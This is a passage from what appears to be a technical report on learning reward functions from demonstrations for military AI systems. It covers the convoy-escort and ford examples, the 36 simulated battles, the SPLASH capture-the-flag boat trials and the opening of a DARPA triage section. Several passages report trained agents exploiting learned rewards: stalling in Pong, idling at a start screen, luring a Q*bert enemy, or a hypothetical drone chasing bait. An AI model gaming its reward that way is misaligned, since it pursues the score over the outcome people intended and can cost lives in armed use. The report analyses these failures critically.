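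An increase in the number of drones can have the same effect as new designs. Ukraine's top commander said in January that Russia could produce more than 400 Shahed-type drones a day and planned to reach 1,000, as Gosselin-Malo reports. When defenders have enough interceptors for every drone, they rarely have to choose which to stop, so their records contain few comparisons. They have to let some through in a much larger attack, which is when the weights matter most and the older data are least informative about them.

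Some of the underlying aims, such as protecting cities and power stations, probably did not change when the jets arrived. The ministry revised its table because "type of drone destroyed" had become a worse measure of how well a unit was protecting them. A reward based on harm prevented would have needed less revision, but units cannot film harm that did not happen. The records instead contain the type of drone and the confirmed hit, and an adversary can change the value of those features by building a different drone.

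## Recovering rewards from 36 simulated engagements

In a simulator, researchers can tell computer-controlled soldiers which strategy to follow and then test whether an algorithm can infer it from their movements. Ukrainian footage and exercise logs don't allow this check because they don't record the true objective. Rucker, Adams and colleagues (2021) ran the test on 36 small simulated battles in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification*. They wanted to identify an opponent's strategy, since a force that recognises an overly aggressive enemy can set a trap for it. The US Office of Naval Research and Systems Engineering, Inc. funded the work.

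### How the study built the decision problem

Each battle put 12 red soldiers against 11 blue ones in a gaming combat simulator, on flat open ground 340 metres square. The simulator's AI moved the individual soldiers, and the researchers nudged each force towards a general strategy. Red always assaulted. Blue assaulted in 12 battles, flanked in 13 and fell back in 11. The battles lasted from 54 seconds to almost eight minutes. The researchers recorded each soldier's side, position and health every three seconds.

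To infer a reward from these records, the researchers needed to let an algorithm try other behaviour, so they built a much simpler simulator that replayed a recorded battle and gave the algorithm control of one blue soldier. The state was the match time plus everyone's position and health. The controlled soldier could stay put or take a step in one of eight directions. All the other soldiers followed the recording, so a red soldier would walk the same path even if a blue one stood in it. This made the problem small enough to solve, but it meant the enemy could not react.

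The reward could depend only on six features of the controlled soldier's situation: the distances to the nearest and farthest living red soldiers, the same two distances for blue, and the smallest and largest values of a measure of the angles between the two sides. A kernel, here a function that rates the similarity of two states from 0 to 1, allowed the reward to be a more flexible function of these features than a weighted sum.

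The algorithm first computes a profile of the states that blue visited. It starts with a random reward, trains a policy on it and computes the same kind of profile for that policy. The next reward gives high scores to the kinds of states that blue visited more often than the policy did. The algorithm trains a new policy on this reward and repeats the cycle until the two profiles nearly match. This produces a series of rewards, and the researchers kept the one whose policy had the profile closest to blue's.

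The researchers tried several ways of estimating the profile and kept the one whose rewards looked best on inspection. They set its time horizon arbitrarily at 20. The method they used to train policies inside the loop beat several standard algorithms on 30 random rewards when each had 10,000 interactions with the environment, but it fell short of the exact solution, which needed too much memory for the full problem.

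### How well the rewards revealed the strategy

The researchers then tested whether the learned rewards showed the strategy more clearly than the behaviour profiles from which the algorithm had derived them. They grouped the battles into three clusters without using the strategy labels. Clustering by profile showed little pattern. Clustering by reward put 9 of the 11 retreats in one cluster and 20 of the 25 assaults and flanking attacks in another. The remaining seven battles were those in which the forces had started very close together. Clustering by reward therefore separated retreats from attacks in every battle that began at a greater distance, but it did not separate assaults from flanking attacks.

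A classifier trained on 35 battles also predicted blue's strategy in the remaining one, and this was repeated for all 36. It was right 61 percent of the time when given the profiles and 72 percent when given the rewards. Always guessing "flank" would have scored 36 percent, so both kinds of data carried information about the strategy.

The advantage of rewards over profiles is much less certain, because the rewards classified 26 battles correctly and the profiles 22. Even if the two classifiers differed on only those four battles, all four would favour the same classifier by chance one time in eight. The rewards were also no better than the profiles at recognising flanking.

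Four of the reward classifier's ten errors came from battles with close starts. Soldiers died so quickly in these battles that the simulator's AI had little time to act on its instructions, which left too little evidence of the strategy for any algorithm to recover it.

In a last test, the researchers replaced one soldier with a policy trained on the learned reward. Its path stayed close to the original soldier's until near the end, and Rucker and colleagues attributed the divergence to the small amount of training data. Like Russell, they argue that a learned reward stays useful after conditions change, in their case for predicting an enemy's actions. This claim matters most for military use, but the study did not test it, because every battle used the same kind of ground and the same red strategy, with only small changes in the starting distance.

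### A known strategy, but no known reward

The scripts provided reliable labels of intent that would not have been available with human soldiers. Researchers would have had to ask the soldiers afterwards what they were trying to do, and some answers would have been incomplete or wrong.

However, the known answer was only the name of a strategy. Nobody had written a reward function for "flank", so the researchers had no true reward to compare with the learned one and could not have calculated regret. They showed that different strategies lead to recognisably different rewards, which is enough to identify an opponent's strategy from a short list. If a machine takes the reward as its own objective, the reward must also rank the machine's options correctly in situations that did not occur in any of the battles.

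The study also did not test human intent. Each blue force followed one scripted strategy for the whole battle. A human commander might open with an assault as a feint, call off an attack when casualties mount, or hold fire because civilians are nearby. The six features measure distances and angles among soldiers, so they could not represent a concern for civilians even if the demonstrators had shown one.

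### Changes to a reward that behaviour cannot reveal

Identifiability concerns whether the data determine a single reward function or only narrow it down to a set of candidates. At least two kinds of change to a reward leave an optimal demonstrator's behavior the same.

Scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number c, giving R′ = cR. Every plan's return is also multiplied by c, so the best plan stays the best. In the evacuation example from the start of the report, the direct route had a return of 5.58 and the long route 5.31. Doubling the reward changes these to 11.16 and 10.62, so the aircraft still takes the direct route.

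Potential-based shaping takes any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and pays the agent for moving to states where Φ is higher:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s. Over a mission that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms come to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

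Each later Φ term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel, provided Φ is zero where the mission ends. This leaves only the starting state's term, which is the same for every plan. If Φ(s₀) is 2, the two routes' returns fall to 3.58 and 3.31, and the direct route's return is still higher by 0.27. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit this result to a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. The 1999 paper also showed that, apart from rescaling, no other change to the reward is guaranteed to preserve optimal behaviour when the dynamics are unknown.

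### A convoy escort that learns the wrong reward

Scaling and shaping are harmless while the environment stays the same. A worse problem arises when two quite different goals lead to the same behaviour in every demonstration. Suppose pilots in a simulator fly an armed drone that escorts a supply convoy, and in every run one enemy team attacks from beside the road. The first three rows of the table give the results of the pilot's options in those runs, and the last two describe a situation the simulator never produced.

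| Situation | Escort's choice | Trucks lost | Minutes near the enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every simulated run | Fly at the attackers | 0 | 8 |
| Every simulated run | Hold behind the convoy | 3 | 2 |
| Every simulated run | Return to base | 5 | 0 |
| Bait and ambush | Chase the bait | 4 | 9 |
| Bait and ambush | Stay with the convoy | 0 | 2 |

The pilots always fly at the attackers. A reward for protecting the convoy, which subtracts a point for each truck lost, explains this choice, since 0 is better than −3 or −5. A reward for staying close to the enemy, with a point for each minute, explains it equally well, since 8 is better than 2 or 0. So does any blend of the two:

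R = −w × (trucks lost) + (1 − w) × (minutes near the enemy)

where w is any number from 0 to 1. A million more runs of the same kind would not narrow the range of w. Asking judges to rank the three options would not help either, because both rewards put them in the same order.

In the new situation, the enemy shows one vehicle as bait and withdraws it up a side valley while a second team waits for the convoy. With w at 0.5, chasing the bait scores 2.5 and staying scores 1. Chasing scores higher for any w below 7/11 (about 0.64). A drone with such a reward flies skillfully up the valley, its reward model scores the flight highly, and the convoy loses four trucks. That loss is the drone's regret under the protection reward, and it results from a wrong learned reward rather than goal misgeneralization.

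Researchers have known about this ambiguity since the method's early days. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) described the whole set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Martin's university lecture slides, *Lecture6 IRL*, point out that this set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because all behaviour is equally good if nothing earns anything. Ng and Russell therefore needed a rule for choosing among the candidates. One that Martin describes is to pick the reward that makes the gap between the best and second-best action as large as possible. If both convoy rewards run from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best, the gap is 0.6 for protection and 0.75 for closeness, so this tie-breaking rule would pick closeness without using any information about what the pilots wanted.

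Pilots who sometimes made mistakes would be more informative. Under the exponential odds model from the strike-archive example, a pilot who cared only about protection would fly at the attackers about 20 times for each time they held back, while one who cared only about closeness would do so about 403 times. With enough runs, an analyst could tell the two apart. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that unlimited data on the choices of a demonstrator who errs in exactly this way leave far fewer candidate rewards than data from a perfect one.

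This inference depends on how consistently the pilot is assumed to choose, however. A pilot who valued only closeness, but chose half as consistently, would also hold back about once for every 20 attacks. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) presents a method that estimates the reward and the players' consistency together in competitive games, but the method assumes the overall size of the reward's weights is known. Skalse and colleagues also acknowledge that human demonstrators rarely fit either the perfect model or the noisy one.

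### When a learned reward survives new dynamics

Shaping can stop being harmless when the environment changes. Suppose a supply vehicle's learned reward includes a bonus for turning left at a junction, because the left road led to the depot in training. The bonus only rewarded progress then and did not change the best route. If somebody later destroys the bridge on the left road, the vehicle still gets the bonus for turning left. Fu and colleagues show that this can happen whenever a reward includes such bonuses for actions, because each bonus depends on where the action led in training.

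A learned reward provably gives optimal behaviour under any dynamics if it and the true reward both depend only on the state, it reproduces the expert's choices in the training environment, and the training dynamics are "decomposable". Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and dynamics are decomposable if a chain of such links connects every pair of states. Under these conditions, the learned reward equals the true one plus a constant. Conversely, if the true reward depends only on the state, then any learned reward that gives optimal behaviour under all dynamics provably must also depend only on the state.

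Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's moves from a learner's and builds the reward from the classifier's output. It splits that output into a reward for the current state and a shaping term that captures the bonuses for progress. Engineers can then keep the reward and discard the shaping term.

Fu and colleagues tested this by learning a reward in one simulated environment and training a new policy on it in another. In a maze whose walls moved between training and test, only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The other methods led the agent along its old path, which was now blocked. In a harder test, a four-legged robot learned to run before its two front legs were shrunk and disabled. With the state-only reward, it learned to turn around and crawl with its hind legs, and scored 130.3. A copied policy scored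 −58.8 and did not move forward. Training on the true reward scored 315.5, so the learned reward transferred but achieved only about 41% of that score.

The state-only condition can also hurt performance. In a benchmark where the environment did not change, it roughly halved AIRL's score on a simulated running robot. Military objectives, such as a rule to warn before firing, often concern actions as well as states. Engineers can sometimes rewrite such a rule in terms of states, for example by recording whether a warning has been given, but only if they recognize the need to do so.

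The theorem doesn't help with the convoy escort either, because it assumes that the learned reward reproduces the expert's choices in every state, and no pilot ever faced the bait. Skalse and colleagues show that an optimal expert's demonstrations leave the reward almost unconstrained in states the expert never visits. The main restriction is that the reward can't make those states so valuable that an optimal expert would have gone there. If good pilots never let the convoy take a hit, their demonstrations contain almost no information about what the drone should do after one.

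Skalse and colleagues also prove a much more pessimistic result about moving from a simulator to the world. It applies when the reward may depend on an action's outcome as well as on the state and the action. Suppose a truck in a simulator is equally likely to cross a ford or get stuck, and the true rewards are 4 for crossing and −4 for getting stuck. These average 0, but so do rewards of −6 for crossing and 6 for getting stuck. An optimal driver therefore behaves the same way under both pairs, and no demonstration in the simulator could rule out the absurd one. If the truck crosses the real ford 90 percent of the time, the expected reward for attempting it is 3.2 under the true rewards and −4.8 under the others.

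The theorem extends this to every state and action where the dynamics differ. For any set of values for those actions in the new environment, some reward that fits the training data perfectly will produce them. Even a small change in dynamics can therefore remove any guarantee if it affects enough states.

This is compatible with Fu and colleagues' result, because the ambiguity disappears if the reward cannot depend on the outcome. The guarantee of transfer therefore comes from the engineers' assumption about the form of the reward, which demonstrations from a single environment can't confirm.

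### Low error can hide high regret

Engineers usually judge a reward model by its average error on data like its training data, which is a weak safeguard. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a low enough average error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic sets of training data for which a reward model can meet that standard and still lead to a policy with high regret. The paper also finds similar problems when training penalises departures from a reference policy.

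The reason is that an average gives little weight to rare behaviour, and optimization can make rare behaviour common. Suppose the convoy pilots had chased the bait in one of every 1,000 training runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reward model correctly gives the good runs 0.9, but it gives the chase a 1 when its true value is 0. The average error is only 0.001. Training the drone to maximize this score then makes it chase the bait every time it appears.

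The average error would have to be below 0.001 to rule out a mistake of this size, and below one in a million for behaviour that appeared once in a million runs. An engineer who doesn't know how rare the important cases are cannot say what error is low enough.

### When the other side is choosing too

This approach treats the enemy as part of the environment, and Rucker and colleagues implemented it by replaying the enemy's movements. They considered methods that model both sides as decision-makers, but judged that these needed significant advances before they could be used in combat scenarios. Their main objection was that most such methods assume an equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone.

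Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, work out what an analyst can recover if that assumption holds. They study zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and let both players make some mistakes. Each player favours options with higher expected payoffs against the other's usual mix of choices. For two options a and b of the player who wants a high payoff,

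log(frequency of a ÷ frequency of b) = η × (expected payoff of a − expected payoff of b)

where η measures how consistently the players choose. The other player's choices follow the same formula with the sign reversed.

If the payoff is a weighted sum of features, each such comparison gives one equation for the weights. A game with m options on one side and n on the other gives m + n − 2 equations, and the weights are unique only if enough of these equations are independent. If the convoy escort and the attackers have three options each, there are four equations, so even unlimited data can determine at most four weights, while a full table of payoffs has nine entries. When the weights aren't unique, the method of Liao and colleagues returns a set of rewards that fit the data. With more data, this set converges to the true set of candidates, which still contains more than one reward. Halving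 the error takes about four times as much data.

In games with many steps, the equations must be sufficient at the step in question and every later one. The basic version also assumes that play reaches every state with some minimum probability. Liao and colleagues describe this assumption as restrictive and offer an alternative that pools information across states. This alternative controls the average error over the states that play usually reaches, which again gives little weight to rare ones.

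Returning a set of rewards seems clearly better than returning one with false confidence. The assumptions about the enemy are harder to accept in war. Two forces that change their drones and tactics every few weeks probably don't stay in equilibrium for long. The ambush team's goal may also not be the exact opposite of the escort's. If a video of one burning truck would satisfy the team, the game isn't zero-sum and the equations no longer describe it.

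### What more environments and more people can fix

Skalse and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that demonstrations from several environments can reduce the ambiguity. In the convoy example, if pilots face the bait and stay with the convoy, their choice rules out every w below 0.64. If they also stay when another bait offers only five extra minutes near the enemy at the cost of one truck, w must be at least 0.83. A few more runs of this kind would narrow the range further.

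These runs help because they separate the two goals. Varying the weather, the terrain and the number of attackers would not separate them if the attackers always went for the convoy, so domain randomization can produce thousands of different-looking runs that leave w as uncertain as before. The 36 battles had the same limitation, since they varied mostly in their strategy labels and hardly at all in their conditions.

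Additional demonstrators help if they make different mistakes or face different choices. If a hundred pilots all fly at the attackers in the same simulator, their demonstrations show almost nothing that the first pilot's didn't. Adding demonstrators who share a bad habit can even make the recovered reward worse. In the army's evacuation exercise, for example, a larger class would only have made the overuse of aircraft look like a better-established preference.

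Demonstrators may also want different things. Rucker and colleagues learned a separate reward for each of the 36 battles. If they had pooled the battles, the algorithm would have tried to fit a single reward to both assaults and retreats. Pooling data from human commanders could similarly produce a compromise objective that none of them holds. Learning a separate reward for each commander avoids this but leaves less data for each reward.

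Engineers can use a set of candidate rewards to choose the next scenario. They train a policy on each of several very different candidates, search the simulator for situations where the policies act differently, and ask people to demonstrate or judge behavior in those situations. This would have exposed the bait if the simulator allowed attackers to withdraw. The method works only for goals that the reward can express. If the features cover only trucks lost and minutes near the enemy, every candidate will be some mixture of the two, and none will account for the villagers in the side valley.

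## A reward learned from capture-the-flag, and robot boats on the Charles River

Capture the flag has a score, so researchers can compare a reward learned from it with a known objective, which they could not do for the 36 scripted battles. In *SPLASH!*, Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) learned a reward from 50 simulated games, then ran three games with robot boats on the Charles River in Boston. The US Air Force's basic research office partly funded the work. Few studies combine a reward learned from an adversarial game with a field test. However, the boats copied a human player's choices rather than following a policy trained on the learned reward.

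### The game and its simulator

Two teams of two boats play on a field of 160 by 80 metres, and each team owns one half. A boat grabs the other team's flag by coming within 10 metres of it, and captures it by carrying it back to its own side. A boat on its own side can tag an opponent within 10 metres, and the tagged boat must return to its base before rejoining play. The team with more captures when time runs out wins.

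The simulator, Pyquaticus, is a lightweight Python program for training agents to play this game. According to *Evaluating Collaborative Autonomy in Opposed Environments using Maritime Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (Beason, Novitzky and colleagues, 2024), Pyquaticus's rules and boat movements match those of a test bed with real boats, and a policy trained in the simulator can run directly on the boats' control software.

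The hand-written reward that comes with Pyquaticus shows how easily such rewards go wrong. An agent gets 100 points for a capture and 50 for a grab, and loses 100 for leaving the field. It also gets 100 for tagging an opponent, as much as for a capture, but only 50 if the opponent is carrying the flag, which is when a tag matters most.

In October 2023, six teams from universities and defence laboratories played 22 games of capture-the-flag with real boats. A team earned 1 point for grabbing the flag and 2 more for capturing it. Beason and colleagues report that boats following hand-written rules averaged 8 points a game and a simple baseline script averaged 5, while policies trained in Pyquaticus on modified versions of the default reward averaged less than 1. Boats running the learned policies stayed near their own flag or along the edges of the field, where wind and rough water pushed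 several of them out of bounds. Beason and colleagues attribute this caution to the long series of moves an agent must make before it first earns any reward for attacking. The result probably understates what the learned policies could do, because a change of location had also caused trouble with their configuration files.

A reward that rose and fell throughout the game would give an agent much more to learn from than one that changed only after rare events. Crowley and colleagues wanted to learn such a reward from human play.

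### Ranking runs by adding noise

Their method builds on two earlier ones. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which learns from recorded runs that somebody has ranked from worst to best. A neural network gives each state a reward, and the ranking loss described at the start of the report trains it to give better runs higher totals than worse ones. Because the network has to learn what makes one run better than another, it may also give higher totals to play that is better than any of the recordings.

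T-REX can learn from rankings that contain some errors. On a simulated hopping robot, it still worked when up to about 15 percent of pairs were ranked wrongly. Paid online workers also ranked videos of eight Atari games, and they agreed with the true scores on only 63 to 88 percent of pairs, depending on the game. The resulting policies still outscored the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

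Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, then removed the need for a person to do the ranking. Their method, D-REX, clones a demonstrator and makes the clone act at random some of the time. It ranks the runs by how often the clone acts at random, assuming that more randomness means worse play. This assumption held on average in the nine games and robot tasks they tried, but according to *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), it may not hold in more complex domains. It is more doubtful against an opponent, because an attacker who always takes the same route is easy to intercept, and a little randomness could help.

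Brown, Goo and Niekum also prove a condition under which a policy trained on a learned reward is certain to beat the demonstrator:

J(best policy) − J(demonstrator) > ε_Φ + 2ε_max ÷ (1 − γ)

J is the expected return under the true reward, and γ is the discount factor. The term ε_Φ measures how far the states the trained policy visits differ from those the best policy visits, and ε_max is the largest error in the learned reward in any state. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum and that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. If γ is 0.99, an error of 0.01 in a single state makes the last term 2. A policy can beat the demonstrator without meeting this condition, but the guarantee depends on the largest error in any state, which nobody can measure for states that the simulator never produces.

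### How SPLASH builds a reward from 50 games

Crowley and colleagues collected 50 games of a human playing against a scripted team in Pyquaticus. The player pressed keys to choose a behaviour for each boat instead of steering it. The seven behaviours were attacking the flag, flanking it along the edge of the field, avoiding opponents, retreating, guarding, tagging, and doing nothing. Programmers had coded each behaviour, and a boat kept following its current one until the player chose another. The human side won 47 games. Crowley and colleagues thank one person for the demonstrations, so the reward may reflect a single player's style.

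A small neural network then learned, by ordinary behavioural cloning, to predict the player's high-level choice in each state. Crowley and colleagues had this policy play 100 games at each of four noise levels, choosing at random 50, 67, 83 or 100 percent of the time. They added games in which the boats did nothing and ranked these below all the rest. They held back the less noisy games from training and discarded any that ended more than two captures ahead, to test later whether the reward could correctly rate play better than that in its training data.

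D-REX compares short snippets of two runs. This works for a running robot, which repeats the same stride, but a snippet of capture the flag may show only a boat guarding its base. D-REX also requires the snippet from the better run to start no earlier than the one from the worse run, which teaches the network that later states are better. Suppose the better of two games was lost 1–3 and the worse one 0–4. D-REX might pair the last minute of the first game with the opening minute of the second, when the score was still 0–0, and teach the network that being two captures behind is better than being level.

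SPLASH compares whole games instead. To keep the comparisons manageable, it uses only one state in 40, or about one every four seconds of play. Pairing games from different noise levels gave 256,000 training pairs, but all of them came from a few hundred noisy games played by a policy cloned from 50 human games.

SPLASH then removes pairs in which the noise ranking contradicts the score. If a game at 50 percent noise ended 1–3 and one at 83 percent ended 2–1, the noise ranking places the defeat above the win, so SPLASH drops the pair. It keeps a pair only if the higher-ranked game has a result at least as good and a margin at least as large as the other's.

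Another constraint concerns the first and last states of each game. The reward at the end of a won game should be higher than at the start of any game, and the reward at the end of a lost game should be lower. For a won game, the added loss is

−log σ( R(last state) − R(first state) )

where σ is the same function as in the ranking loss. For a lost game the sign in front of the logarithm changes to plus, and a draw contributes nothing. The pull from a win therefore fades once the last state scores well above the first, while the pull from a defeat stays strong however low the last state's reward has already fallen. This could make the learned reward treat losing positions more harshly than the game's score does.

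Two smoothing penalties complete the method. One penalises changes in reward between successive sampled states, and the other penalises changes in the rate of change. Without them, the network might give erratic rewards to the states between samples, which it is not trained on. Smooth rewards are easier to learn from, but the second penalty discourages abrupt drops in reward even when they are warranted, as when an armed system fires on an ambulance.

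### What the simulated games established

The cloned policy won 99 of 100 simulated games against the scripted team, by an average of 1.89 captures. Crowley and colleagues also trained an identical network on the same 50 games to copy the low-level steering commands. That network won 2 of 100 games and lost by an average of 1.86 captures.

The paper's clearest result is that recording high-level choices makes far better use of a few demonstrations, which matters to an army with only a few hundred recorded decisions from exercises. Some of the advantage came from the programmers' work, however, because the winning network only had to choose among seven behaviours that already worked, while the other had to learn to steer as well. The winning network is also limited to those seven behaviours.

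Crowley and colleagues then compared the learned reward with the game's score, which is a team's captures minus its opponent's. SPLASH's predictions were much closer to the score than D-REX's, including on the less noisy held-out games. During a game, the SPLASH reward rose when the human-derived team captured a flag and fell when the opponent did, whereas the D-REX reward was too noisy to follow. Removing SPLASH's pruning, its constraint on first and last states, or its smoothing made the reward signal worse.

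However, the numbers describing each state include each team's captures. A network that subtracted one team's captures from the other's would satisfy the constraint on first and last states, and its reward would rise and fall at the right moments. It would probably also rank many of the pairs left after pruning correctly, but not all. The ranking loss adds up the reward over a whole game, so a two-capture lead won late can add up to less than a one-capture lead won early. Such a network would contain no information about tactics. The earlier methods guarded against this. In the Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues masked the score and the number of lives on the screen, so the network's reward had to depend on the play itself.

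The SPLASH network probably learned to do more than subtract one capture count from the other. Access to the score can't fully explain its success, because D-REX did badly in the same environment. Retraining the network without the two counts would show how much it learned about good positions, but Crowley and colleagues don't report such a test.

### Three games on the river

Crowley and colleagues field-tested the cloned policy on Heron boats, small uncrewed surface vessels made by Clearpath. The other team ran the same script as in the simulator.

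| Game | Captures, cloned policy–script | Grabs, cloned policy–script | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1–2 | 2–4 | 14 min 8 s |
| Second | 2–1 | 2–2 | 9 min 30 s |
| Third | 2–2 | 3–3 | 14 min 51 s |

The cloned policy lost one game, won one and drew one, and each side made five captures overall. As in the simulator, one of the policy's boats tagged or trapped the attackers while the other went for the flag.

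Three games are too few to estimate a win rate. One win in three is compatible, at the 95 percent level, with any true rate from about 1 to 91 percent. But if the policy still won 99 percent of its games on the river, it would have only about a 3 in 10,000 chance of winning no more than one of three, so its near-total dominance in the simulator did not carry over. Some of the difference might come from the match rules, since two of the river games ran longer than the 12-minute limit in the human games.

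The current explains at least part of the drop. Several times it pushed an attacking boat out of bounds as it moved along the edge of the field, and the boat had to return home before rejoining the game. Crowley and colleagues suspect that the policy would otherwise have made more captures. Boats had also drifted out of bounds in the 2023 contest. The edge is a sensible route in a simulator without currents, and the player's choices could not have shown that it was risky on a river.

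The policy failed to transfer fully because the physical dynamics had changed. The other three kinds of shift described earlier were almost absent. The opponent and the objective stayed the same, and the boats did not need cameras or radar to find each other because a computer on shore sent each boat the score and the positions and headings of all the others. This was a reasonable way to isolate the effect of wind, water and hardware, but it also made the river far more like the simulator than a battle would be.

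### What the river games can say about the reward

Crowley and colleagues also argue that because the cloned policy carried over from the simulator to the river, their method must be able to learn accurate rewards for tasks as complex as real ones.

The three boat games did not test the learned reward, because the boats ran the cloned policy, which is an input to reward learning. SPLASH clones the player, generates noisy games from the clone, and then fits the reward. The boats' results would have been the same even if the reward network had been useless.

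The best evidence for the paper's conclusion is indirect. The noisy games that trained the reward came from this policy in this simulator. If the policy had failed on the water, those games and any reward learned from them would have had little to do with the real task. Since the policy played about as well as the script and kept the same strategy, the simulated game must resemble the real one in important ways. This makes it more plausible, but does not show, that the reward would still rank real games correctly.

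The paper reports the learned reward only for simulated games. The shore computer already had the state of each river game, so the researchers could have run the reward network on the logs to see whether its output still rose and fell with the captures, and whether it gave a low score to a boat drifting towards the boundary. This would have required no new training and no more time on the water.

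Even a successful check of that kind would have involved just one opponent. The demonstrations, the 100 test games and the river games all used the same scripted opponent, which steers its boats as if some objects attracted them and others repelled them. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) points out that watching an agent repeatedly against a fixed opponent reveals its preferences only under that interaction. This is a bigger problem for SPLASH because its reward is meant to track progress, which depends on how the enemy will respond. When the cloned policy attacked with only one boat, the script tended to send both of its own boats forward and leave its flag unguarded. A good progress measure for those games should therefore give a high reward when both enemy boats cross the centre line, but against a team that had hidden a third boat near its flag, the same reward would send the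 attacker toward a defended flag.

SPLASH also needs the game's own score, both for the pruning and for the constraint on first and last states. Crowley and colleagues argue that a measure of success is often easy to define once the runs exist. This is true for many tasks, including some military ones, such as getting a supply convoy to its destination. But if engineers can already say which runs succeeded, the learned reward serves mainly as a denser training signal for an objective they know. The poor results of 2023 suggest that such a signal would be valuable, but it doesn't help when it is hard to decide what counts as success, for example how many wounded soldiers a captured bridge is worth.

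Ranking the "do nothing" games last builds a human judgement into the reward. Brown, Goo and Niekum made the same choice in D-REX and acknowledged that doing nothing may be the best policy in extremely risky situations. Soldiers often face such situations, where holding fire or staying hidden can be the right decision. A reward learned this way would start with a bias towards action, and extra games would not correct it if the ranking always put inaction last.

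### Policies trained on learned rewards

Crowley and colleagues leave training an agent on the SPLASH reward to future work, and nobody seems to have published that test. The earlier methods included this step, and their results suggest that it matters. D-REX policies beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, and T-REX policies did so in seven of eight Atari games. In Breakout, T-REX scored 221, compared with 32 for the best demonstration.

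The exceptions were severe. In the adventure game Hero, the best demonstration given to T-REX scored 13,235 and the trained policy scored 0. In Pong, a table-tennis game, T-REX learned a reward that was higher for long games that neither side clearly won, and a D-REX policy lost by an average of 9.5 points although its demonstrator had won by 3.7. Before Brown, Goo and Niekum added the do-nothing runs to D-REX, some agents sat at a game's start screen and collected tiny rewards for staying alive. Similarly, in capture the flag, if the network gives a high reward for every second that a team is ahead, an agent might protect a one-flag lead instead of trying for another.

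How closely a learned reward matches the true score on recorded games also does not reliably predict how well the resulting policy will perform. The T-REX reward for the arcade game Q*bert matched the true score poorly on recorded runs, yet the trained policy scored 32,346, while the best demonstration scored 800. The policy had found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board. This trick appeared in no demonstration and happened to earn points, but training could just as easily find a harmful trick. *Imitating the Imperfect* criticises both T-REX and D-REX for training against a fixed reward, which lets the agent drift away from the training data.

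These success rates are also somewhat inflated, because for each game Brown and colleagues trained three policies that differed only in their random starting values and reported the one with the highest true score. Engineers could not choose among policies this way for a weapon whose true objective nobody can score.

The nearest later test in a combat setting is probably *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026), which used a small battle from the computer game StarCraft. At each stage of reward learning, the researchers trained policies on the current learned reward and had them play 100 times. With three of the four methods compared, the win rate eventually matched that of policies trained on the true reward. This is good evidence that a learned reward can be accurate enough for training combat policies. But the demonstrator knew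 the true reward and the best strategy, which no human commander does, and the tests used the same simulated battle as the learning.

Work on boats has made progress with the problem of currents. *Sim2Sea* (2026) tested a navigation policy on a 17-ton vessel. A version trained without domain randomization weaved, and one without memory of recent states manoeuvred erratically and collided. Memory would probably help in capture the flag as well, since a single snapshot doesn't show that a boat is drifting, and Crowley and colleagues plan to include the history of the game in later versions. *Sim-to-Real RL for ASVs using SysID* (2026) instead adjusts the simulator until the simulated boat moves like the real one in recordings, then tests the resulting policies on a river. It warns that realistic parameters don't guarantee better performance. Both approaches could help a boat stay inside the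 boundary, but they wouldn't reveal whether a learned reward rewards the wrong behaviour.

Capture the flag remains a good way to test a learned reward, because researchers can run it on the water and keep score. *The First International Maritime Capture the Flag Competition* (Dasgupta, Novitzky and colleagues, 2025) describes the first public contest, which had teams of three and tried the best entries on real boats. AAMAS's *FIRST CALL FOR PARTICIPATION* (2025) announced a second contest, open to reinforcement learning and other techniques. A team could enter one policy trained on the SPLASH reward and another trained on captures alone, and play both against opponents that neither had met. The difference in captures would show what the learned reward had gained or lost, and researchers could tell from the logs whether the first policy had failed to steer or had steered well towards something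 other than the flag.

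## Triage algorithms matched to medics' choices in DARPA's In the Moment program

Triage means deciding which casualties to treat first, and unlike capture the flag, it has no agreed score. Two experienced medics with the same patients and supplies can choose differently without either being wrong. In 2022 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced In the Moment, a programme to build algorithms for such decisions. It is probably the most direct attempt so far to base a military system's objective on the choices of the people who would otherwise decide. Its researchers measure what a medic tends to favour, steer a language model towards similar choices, and ask medics whether they would delegate decisions to it.

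In the Moment's approach came from medical imaging, where radiologists often disagree about an organ's exact boundary, so researchers check whether an algorithm's boundary falls within the range that experts draw. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) proposed comparing algorithms' hard decisions with the range of experts' decisions in the same way. Matt Turek, the programme manager, argued that fixed risk values would not work in combat because a commander's intent changes from one scenario to the next. DARPA (2023) chose Raytheon BBN Technologies and Soar Technology to measure how people decide, and Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research to build the algorithms.

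### Turning a medic's answers into a profile

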